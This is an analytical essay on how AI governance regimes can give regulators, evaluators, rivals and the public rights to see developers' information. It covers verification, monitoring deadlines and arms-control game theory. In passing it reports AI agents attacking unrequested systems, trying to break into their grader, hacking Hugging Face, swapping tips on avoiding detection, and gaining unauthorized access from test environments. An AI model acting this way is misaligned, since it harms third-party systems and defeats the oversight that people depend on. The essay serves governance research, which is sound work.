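# Who sees what in an AI governance regime: information access rights and their design

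## What an information access right is and who holds one now

AI governance is the body of laws, contracts and promises that governments and companies use to try to control how people build and use powerful AI models. Almost all of it depends on facts that a few companies hold. A frontier developer, meaning a company or state project that trains the most capable models, knows what its newest model did in testing and how much of its own research that model now carries out. Regulators, rivals and voters mostly know only what the developer has told them. An information access right entitles a named party to obtain specified information, whether or not the developer would have offered it.

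Such rights became pressing in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer because models now help to build their successors, and that this could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. He also worried about an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported that four leading American developers endorsed a possible pause that same weekend. But David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, had repeatedly dismissed calls for oversight as an attempt by the leading companies to capture their regulators, and Olson found that few people trusted either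 the companies or the safety groups close to them. Outsiders have little way to settle who is right, since most of the evidence is inside the companies.

### The five parts

An access right has five parts: who holds it, what information it covers, how the holder gets that information, how soon, and what the holder may pass on. If a drafter doesn't specify one of these, the developer will usually end up deciding it, because the developer has the information.

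The arrangement between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has every element of an information access right. The holders are six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes what they get as "employee-like access", provided through company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Amodei promised that the access would be ongoing, so in principle the evaluators need not wait for a scheduled inspection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the rules for sharing what they learn. METR publishes its findings, Anthropic may redact any non-public information from them, and METR may tell readers that Anthropic did so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.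 Anthropic chose to create this right by agreement, and no law required it to do so.

Voluntary disclosure differs from an access right because the developer chooses what to disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an open-source repository. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips on avoiding detection. Nobody reading the July disclosure could have known that anything was missing, but a party with a right to see the incident log could have asked for the log.

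An audit is an examination of a company's work by someone separate from the people who did it. Auditors need access to information, but they can work with very little. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single document, the internal version of the company's risk report (a developer's written assessment of the dangers its models pose). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

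Verification is narrower and means that another party checks whether a claim about compliance is true, without relying on the word of whoever made it. The closest thing to a current example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which the evaluators had the private report and extensive other non-public data. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low. But they thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold, and this disagreement would have been hard to support from the public report alone.

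### What there is to see

Seven kinds of information come up often in this field, and they differ a good deal in who would be harmed if they spread.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. A thief, rival or hostile state gets the whole product without the developer's safeguards. The developer loses its investment, and the public bears the risk of misuse. Some companies, however, publish their weights. Olson notes that most of the best open models come from Chinese startups and that some American firms use them to save money. The harm from copied weights therefore depends heavily on what the model can do.

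Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models better. Many can be memorized, so they are easy to leak, and a leak can't be undone. Rivals gain the most from a leak. The developer loses its lead, and anyone who wants slower progress also loses because the whole field speeds up. Anthropic cited this risk to METR to explain its redactions, which it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

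Training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model, is a more awkward case. A regulator or a treaty partner can use the figure to judge how large a project is, and nobody could build a weapon from the figure alone. But competitors can also learn from it what the developer is spending and where it is investing, and Anthropic says it considers compute too commercially sensitive to publish.

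Evaluation results record what a model can do and how it behaves under test. Customers and governments benefit from seeing them, but a developer with bad results loses sales. The headline result is usually safe to share, but the details may not be. For example, a full account of how a model broke into a test network would also show readers how to break into networks.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Governments and the public have a strong interest in it, because a model that speeds up research can change the world before anyone outside the company has heard of it. The developer fears that disclosure would show rivals how to get the same speed-up. METR's October assessment dealt with this subject, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

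Incidents are events in which a model caused harm or got around its restrictions. When a company reports one, other developers can check their own systems for the same fault, and victims can repair the damage. But reporting hurts the company's reputation, and early details may help attackers if the flaw hasn't been fixed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists several recent disclosures, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to third-party systems from test environments.

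Safety plans set out what a developer intends to do as its models become more dangerous. Of the seven, they are the least risky to publish. Publishing them lets outsiders check the company's later conduct against its stated plans, and the main risk is that details of security and monitoring would help someone trying to get around them.

### Two promises from September 2026

Amodei's essay proposed that every frontier developer host a standing team of outside evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. It immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well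 as finished models (roughly, whether a model's aims are the ones its makers intended). Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees.

The case for the pledge rests on Amodei's admission that, although Anthropic's published safety documents already ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). According to Nolan, the evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

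Anthropic announced on October 15 that the METR team had started and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working with it as evaluators. METR's first results under the new terms came out on November 5. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but the evidence was subject to redaction by Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with a promise of no editorial control unless the promise covered only conclusions, which depends on the evaluator's contract. A company can also easily withdraw a pledge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, and *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI has backed a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would make them compulsory.

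The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. President Donald Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the terms at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and any unintended hacking by the models
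- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards.

The Accord grants little access. It lets an auditor of the company's choosing check whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The published wording doesn't specify what the auditor may open or how quickly, and it names only the board committee as a recipient of the auditor's reports. Governments and the public get no right to see anything, although the signatories expect the arrangement to give the public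 confidence. Mascellino points out that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and the signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the job as done.

### Who can see what in December 2026

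The American government relies mostly on the consent of the country's AI developers for access to their models and information. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before any wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The order creates no licensing requirement and no power to block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, also has agreements with developers that let it evaluate models before and after release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Some state laws, including California's SB 53, add reporting requirements.

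The public cannot see much of how the order works either. Agencies use a classified process to decide which models it covers, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that they could widen or narrow the scope without public notice. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it.

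Foreign governments have very unequal access to information. The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on the makers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) contrasted this with the American order. China has a new hotline with Washington for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. Rival companies have no right to inspect one another, though Elon Musk has proposed that leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release.

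The table applies to American developers that keep their weights private.

| Party | What it can see | On what footing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything it records about its own models | Ownership |
| Rival companies | Released models, public reports, talks on standards | Public material and the Accord |
| US government | Some models before release, some reports | Mostly voluntary agreements |
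| Foreign governments | EU: required reports; China: hotline alerts | EU law; a US–China arrangement |
| Outside evaluators | Near-staff access at Anthropic; elsewhere it varies | Terms the developer accepts |
| The public | Released models, redacted reports, evaluators' conclusions | Mostly the developer's choice |

### Credibility and stability

Credibility and stability are useful measures for judging any of these arrangements. Credibility is the degree to which other parties have good reason to believe a claim or promise. Stability is the degree to which each party keeps finding it better to stay in an agreement and comply than to cheat or leave. Access makes a company's claims more credible when the holder can look beyond the material the company has prepared and others trust the holder. METR may not have that trust, since Olson reports that skeptics see its financial and personal ties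 to Anthropic as disqualifying in the eyes of competitors.

Access can make an agreement more or less stable. A company that expects to be caught cheating has less reason to cheat, at least if getting caught has consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools, such as a duty to fix what the testers find. But a company that expects its methods to leak to rivals has a reason to refuse access or leave the agreement. Theorists have tried to work out formally how much monitoring an agreement can include before parties refuse or leave. Anthropic's redactions in November probably made it easier for the company to keep giving METR access, but they also left everyone else relying on METR's word for most of the evidence.

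## Working out what each party needs to know

Whether Anthropic redacted too much of METR's November findings depends on what each reader needed to know. A drafter can work that out in five steps:

1. State the rule that the developer or state must follow.
2. Write the claim that would be true if it had complied, with dates and quantities in it.
3. List the evidence that would establish the claim.
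4. Name the fewest people who must see that evidence.
5. Set how soon they must see it.

Suppose a rule requires a human expert to review every change to the code and data a developer uses to train its frontier models. The developer might claim that a qualified employee approved each of October's changes before it took effect. The evidence would be the log of changes, the matching approvals, and enough of the changes themselves to tell whether the reviewers had read them. The log reveals little, but the changes may contain algorithmic secrets. So a few evaluators could read a sample of the changes on the company's premises, while the regulator gets the counts and exceptions and the public gets the percentage that complied. The evaluators need to finish before the developer trains its next model with the altered code, since any sabotage would otherwise carry over into that model.

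A common error is to start at the third step, without a rule or a claim in mind. Drafters who do this tend to ask for everything. A demand for "all safety records" exposes secrets the inspectors don't need and gives the developer a defensible reason to refuse.

When only one team can read the evidence, nobody else can check its judgment. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to read it. With evidence that ambiguous, one team is probably too few. A second team would add some risk of leaks, but I think it would also make the review much more credible.

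### Models at work inside the company

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence that developers could include in reports on their internal use of AI. California and the European Union both require these reports, but neither specifies in much detail what they must contain.

The definition is useful in itself because it covers any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a developer, meaning work that materially shapes the company's research, development or infrastructure. Earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use, so a developer could escape the duty by releasing the model. But a model that writes training code can do the same damage whether or not customers have it.

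The list has four categories:

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; how internal models differ from public ones | Outsiders can spot a jump in ability before release | Rivals learn of new models or shifts in strategy, and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work unsteered; share of training changes that an expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how far an accident might spread | Rivals learn workflows; thin oversight attracts criticism |
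| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; stress tests; results of misalignment tests | Outsiders can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the models themselves, may learn how to get around the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company responds to incidents | Outsiders can judge insider risk and who controls the models | Embarrassment; companies may avoid looking hard at their own practices |

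Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a high-level summary and giving the details privately to regulators and trusted evaluators. Some of their distinctions would help a drafter decide what to publish and what to report privately. A description of how a company trains a model to behave well generally reveals no particular weakness, but a description of a specific monitor might. A company can report the share of its computing used for internal models without giving the raw amount. It can tell auditors immediately which family a new model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. Charnock and colleagues concede that private reporting won't remove every objection, because a regulator may still dislike what it finds.

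For a developer that won't answer every question, they give priority to four:

- what worrying behavior it monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- how the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- what safety mitigations it has for internal models
- what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method

They chose these because the benefit is large and the burden is small. The last is the most useful for enforcement because it requires a number that an evaluator could recalculate from records.

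Their advice on recipients is less complete. Until the risks of disclosure are clearer, they would let developers decide what to make public. A drafter who accepts this leaves the fourth step to the party with the strongest reason to withhold information.

One proposal is for developers to report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A fixed date is easier to enforce, while a trigger catches changes that fall between dates but relies on the developer to notice and admit them. The trigger could be defined as any change that invalidates the developer's last safety case (its structured argument that the use is safe), a definition the proposal takes from other researchers.

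The larger weakness, which Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, is that a developer could understate the risks if nobody outside can check the report. They think the temptation is weak because a written record could embarrass the company later, but that depends on someone finding out the truth. Asking for documents nobody can check is another common error. It is easy to make because such documents are easy for the developer to produce and make the regulator feel informed. Each item in a report should come with a way to test it. If a report gives the share of changes that were reviewed, for example, the test could be a right to open any 50 of them.

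### Proving that something did not happen

The developer can produce the approvals in the first example because they exist, but a developer that says it has trained no other model has nothing comparable to show. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may have to supply a great deal of evidence of different kinds to prove it lacks one. The state can credibly account for what a known team does, but it will struggle to show that no other team exists.

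For decades, nuclear inspectors have had to work out whether countries have material they haven't declared. For 2024, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that "all nuclear material" in 75 countries remained in peaceful use, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61 countries, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material.

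Harack and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the burden. The parties declare their sites and activities, which gives inspectors a limited set of claims to test. Inspectors also look for omissions and inconsistencies. Finally, they can count a finite resource such as computing power, because chips fully occupied with known work cannot also be doing hidden work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) used this last idea in an early design for monitoring chips. Under that design, a developer shows that it did no forbidden training runs partly by proving which runs it did.

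Counting also lets a drafter replace an absolute claim with a limit. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and in practice runs them at 40% of that speed. If inspectors can account for the work of 95,000, the other 5,000 can together perform 2 x 10^18 operations a second, and would need about 58 days to reach 10^25. The inspectors can then certify that any hidden training run on those chips over 58 days used at most about 10^25 operations. That may be enough, even though they can't certify that there was no hidden training.

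That leaves the chips inspectors don't know about. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, separates correctness (known chips are doing what their owner declared) from completeness (there are no other chips), and looks for the others through their electricity use. A site with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about as much power as 20 American households, day and night, so it stands out if it has its own meter. A site behind the meter of a large factory or office doesn't, so someone has to inspect it in person. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take about as many inspections as the American workplace safety agency already makes, roughly 30,000 a year. A government that wants to find out could afford this, but it shows how much more it can cost to check that there are no other chips than to check what the known ones are doing.

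### Evidence the developer could not select

A developer can also mislead by choosing what to disclose, even if every detail disclosed is accurate. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, measured how much a developer can mislead this way with models that make predictions about people. They used four standard datasets: two on credit, one on rearrest and one on income. For each dataset, they first found a reference model, the most accurate one an honest analyst would get from an ordinary search. They then acted as a developer with a stake in the outcome and fitted between 2,398 and 2,782 models per dataset, varying the model type, settings, data cleaning and random starting points.

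A model passed the accuracy check if its error, L(f), was at most (1 + ε)L*, where L* is the reference model's error and ε is the tolerance. Chou and colleagues counted the people for whom at least one passing model reversed the reference model's decision. In one version, they added checks on how well the model ranked people, whether its probabilities matched real outcomes, and whether it treated groups evenly.

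| Dataset | Reversible at 1% tolerance | At 1%, with the extra checks | Reversible at 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Rearrest | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Income | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

These figures don't mean that one model could reverse all those decisions at once, since different people may need different models. But a developer in a dispute with one customer needs only one model.

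Averages can be manipulated in the same way. With data on California wildfires, the reference model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme fire growth to climate change. Other models within 1% of its accuracy gave estimates from -11% to 48%.

More access doesn't necessarily help. An auditor who can only query the model will miss the selection, and so will one who has all the training data and code, because the chosen model does come from that code. Pre-registration, in which the developer commits to a search plan before running it, catches the selection. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, and found no setting where pre-registration was compulsory. For models in continuous use, where a plan would soon go out of date, they recommend keeping dated versions, so that a dispute is judged on the version that made the decision.

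They tested only models that work on tables of data, and they say language models may behave differently. No developer can train thousands of frontier models to find a flattering one, but it can save many snapshots of the same model and vary the prompts, tools and tests, which takes much less computing. The same kind of selection is therefore probably possible with language models. The safest rule is for the evaluator, or a random draw, to pick the version and the tests from a list the developer has already committed to.

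Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a rule that follows the five steps quite closely. It would slow AI progress by limiting the share of computing that a company spends on making models more capable, which falls from 66% to 20% in their example. The claim is the company's breakdown of its computing, and the evidence is a database of every workload, recording who ran it, on which chips and for how long. An outside auditor checks the breakdown, and the public sees it every two weeks. The company must also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it classed as unrelated to capabilities. These are chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used.

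If a mislabeled project uses 10% of the computing in that class, 30 independent draws have about a 96% chance of hitting it at least once (1 - 0.9^30). For a project that uses 1%, the chance is only 26%, though it rises to about 98% over six months of reports. A hit only reveals the project, and someone still has to recognize that the company has misdescribed it. Dean and Larsen therefore want the report to go through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, such as a company's financial disclosures.

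### How soon is soon enough

The deadline should depend on how fast a party could complete a violation. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the IAEA's principle that detection time should roughly match the time a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon.

For AI training, the equivalent is the number of operations that a site can perform while nobody is watching:

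operations = chips x speed per chip x share of speed in use x seconds

An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second (Parshall gives 989 trillion). At 40% use, 100,000 of these chips perform 4 x 10^19 operations a second. A ten-day gap in monitoring lasts 864,000 seconds, long enough for about 3.5 x 10^25 operations. If the agreement forbids hidden runs of 10^25 operations or more, the gap must be shorter than 10^25 / (4 x 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

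| Gap in monitoring | Operations possible at this site |
|---|---|
| 2.9 days | 1.0 x 10^25 |
| 10 days | 3.5 x 10^25 |
| 14 days | 4.8 x 10^25 |
| 29 days | 1.0 x 10^26 |
| 90 days | 3.1 x 10^26 |

Recent evidence suggests that a limit as low as 10^25 operations is reasonable. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The site in this example could complete a run of that size in 29 days, so an inspector who came every two months could miss it. Many of the models needed considerably fewer than 10^26 operations, and some of those might be trained within a ten-day gap.

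Hidden sites are also harder to find when the training run is smaller. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^27 operations spread over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. A run of 10^26 operations would need roughly a tenth of that power, or about 3 megawatts, which is below that detection level.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models need not include the largest ones, and that the important question is how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov is right about what Anthropic's statement covers, but the computing power needed for any given capability keeps falling as methods improve. If training becomes three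 times as efficient each year, the current rate Parshall assumes, a hidden run could achieve in one day next year what takes 2.9 days now. An agreement that sets a fixed number therefore needs a date for revising that number.

Short gaps in monitoring can also add up. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a developer could present the parts of one large run as several unrelated smaller ones. Similarly, a developer could save a hidden run when inspectors arrive and resume it when they leave. Four gaps of two and a half days would give it the same ten days, so the rule has to limit total unmonitored time over a long period.

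The 2.9 days must cover everything that happens before the run stops. If evaluators need a day to interpret the data and the authorities need another day to act, the gap itself can't exceed about 0.9 days. Information often arrives too late to act on because reporting dates usually follow the calendar of the office that reads the reports. Delay is especially harmful here because, as Shavit notes, people can copy a finished model's weights undetected. A quarterly report may be fine for a developer's list of forbidden uses, which changes slowly. For training runs at this site, it could arrive after three hidden models had been trained, each with 10^26 operations.

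## How much rivals must see of each other for an agreement to hold

Closer and faster monitoring makes cheating harder, but monitoring close enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets whose exposure would harm the monitored side. Inspectors who check a data center, for example, may learn how its owner trains models, where its defenses are weak, and how far ahead or behind it is. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this transparency-security tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control, and they work out formally when it leaves no room for a deal.

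### The least monitoring that deters and the most a rival will accept

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often both save money by agreeing on limits. The usual explanation for why they don't agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can always prove it is complying by letting inspectors in, so they wanted to know why states refuse.

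Their model has two states, one that could arm and one that might monitor it. Each round goes as follows:

1. The monitoring state either acts against the other (by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces) or offers to settle their disputes on certain terms.
2. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to arm in secret, which costs money and may fail.
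4. The monitoring state may then detect the attempt. Detection is more likely if the other state is open.

If either state is caught cheating, the deal ends and both go back to the conflict or arms race they would have had without it. A state therefore complies if the risk of losing the deal's benefits outweighs what it could gain by arming. For this to hold, the probability of detection must be above some minimum, which is higher if secret arming works quickly or would shift the balance of power a lot. If spies and satellites alone can reach that minimum, the states can make a deal without inspections.

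Otherwise they need inspections, but a state will allow only so much. The more inspectors see, the better the monitoring state would do in a conflict. Beyond some point it would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The other state can foresee this and won't open itself that far. A deal is possible only if the inspection needed to detect cheating stays within that limit.

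Surprisingly, in this model the two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a cheater would do no better than a state that armed openly with no deal in place, and both sides would save the cost of the race until someone cheated. High stakes therefore rule out an agreement only if inspections also reveal other secrets.

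How much rivals reveal to each other through inspections depends on what else is at the inspected sites. Enrichment plants are large and few, so inspectors can check a ban on making nuclear material without seeing much else. Checking a ban on turning that material into weapons would take them into many military bases. Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI. Inspectors could check a limit on chips by finding every chip at its declared location, but a military that depends on those chips won't want a rival to know where they all are. Frontier data centers are probably among the harder cases, since the machines that hold the evidence of compliance also hold model weights and algorithmic secrets.

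The treaties between the two world wars fit the model fairly well. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to limit air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run low. If France had found out, it would have had less reason to trust Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. An AI developer might likewise refuse access because it wants to hide that it is behind.

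Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but there are only a few of them. It is also hard to judge how severe the tradeoff was in each one without being influenced by whether the rivals made a deal.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the example simplifies the model by treating exposure as a direct loss to the monitored side.

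Suppose a state that breaks a limit on AI training gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 30 if it is caught. If p is the probability of detection, the expected gain from cheating is

10(1 - p) - 30p = 10 - 40p

The expected gain from cheating is zero when the probability of detection, p, is 0.25, so a lower probability won't deter cheating. Suppose also that the deal is worth 6 to the monitored state before subtracting the harm from what monitoring exposes. The state will accept monitoring only if that harm is 6 or less.

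In this example, the state gains 6 from an agreement, and deterring cheating requires a monitoring level p of at least 0.25. If the state's loss from exposure is 40p², it will accept monitoring up to p = √0.15, or about 0.39, so a deal is possible at any level from 0.25 to 0.39. If the loss is 40p, the state will accept nothing above p = 0.15. No deal is possible in that case, because monitoring at 0.25 would lose the state 10, more than the 6 it gains.

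| Probability of detection | Expected gain from cheating | Exposure at 40p² | Exposure at 40p | Exposure at 20p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.9 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.30 | -2 | 3.6 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.40 | -6 | 6.4 | 16 | 8 |

The last column shows the effect of a new method that reveals half as much for the same probability of detection. Exposure at p = 0.25 falls from 10 to 5, and a deal becomes possible at detection probabilities between 0.25 and 0.30. A heavier penalty can also make a deal possible. If the penalty for getting caught were 70 instead of 30, a detection probability of 0.125 would be enough to deter cheating, and exposure would be only 5 even with the more revealing method.

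A less revealing monitoring method seems to have helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to ban intermediate-range missiles in 1987. In the first round of talks, the Americans proposed inspections of any missile facility at any time. They later decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same rights in American factories. In the second round, they offered to use a sensor at a single factory to show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. This is some of Coe and Vaynman's best evidence, because the countries and the missiles were the same in both rounds. But the Soviet leadership changed between rounds, so it is hard to tell how much the sensor mattered.

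### Whether a rival complies and how strong it is

Compliance information is about whether a rival is keeping to the rules, and capability information is about how strong the rival is. An inspector provides compliance information by confirming that no training run exceeded 10^25 operations, and capability information by passing on an unreleased model's test scores. The two are easier to separate when the rules apply to inputs such as computing power. If a rule limits a model's abilities, someone has to measure them, though that person could tell the other parties only whether the model is under the limit.

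Information about rivals' capabilities can be dangerous even if no useful secret leaks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The teams also have a level of enmity, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

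Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1:

| μ (how much capability matters compared with cutting corners) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. When both teams' capabilities are known to everyone, the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. Shared knowledge is therefore riskier, but the ranking can reverse if the teams dislike each other less. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when everyone knows both.

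The teams in this model can't make agreements, so the model is a poor argument against checking compliance with one. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

In their model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. The probability that the leader wins is

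1 / (1 + e^(-m x lead))

where the lead is the difference in scores and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 2, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20.

Whether rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities now depends mostly on m, which is higher when luck matters less. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety to win if they learn that they are close. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gains them little, so the first effect is stronger. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above. Greater enmity lowered safety whatever the rivals knew.

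They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans couldn't check this, believed they were far behind, and built up quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites, and the United States rushed to launch its own within four months. These examples fit the model, but both involve the same two countries at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the boast from the effect of the launch.

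Nobody has measured m for AI. If models now help to build their successors, as Amodei argues, a small lead could grow quickly, which suggests that m is high and that publishing close comparisons of unreleased models is risky. A cautious drafter could give rivals compliance information and let only a neutral evaluator see capabilities. The evaluator shouldn't have a policy of announcing the gap only when it is wide, because rivals would then know from its silence that the gap was narrow.

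### When rivals can see only released models

In both of these racing models, each party chooses its level of safety once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or pace themselves by staying level with safety research. In one version, each firm sees its rival's AI models only when they are deployed, after a fixed delay, so a firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead before its rival reacts.

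The effect of the delay depends on how high the risk is:

- When it is low, the firms won't keep pacing even if the delay is very short.
- When it is moderate, they can keep pacing only if the delay is below a certain limit.
- When it is high, they can keep pacing whatever the delay, because racing wouldn't pay even if the rival never noticed.

To illustrate the moderate case with invented numbers, suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. The firm discounts the future at a rate of 3, safety advances at half the speed of racing, and the danger of disaster is a constant 0.75 once capability passes safety. Pacing is then worth 0.40 to each firm. Racing is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once and 0.44 if it never does. Pacing and racing are worth the same if the rival takes about 0.27 units of time to notice. The unit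 is arbitrary, so converting this delay into weeks would require real estimates of profits and risks.

Access to a rival's internal models, or to a trusted evaluator's findings about them, would shorten the delay without anyone having to release a model early. But it wouldn't guarantee restraint, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, meaning that neither gains by slowing down alone.

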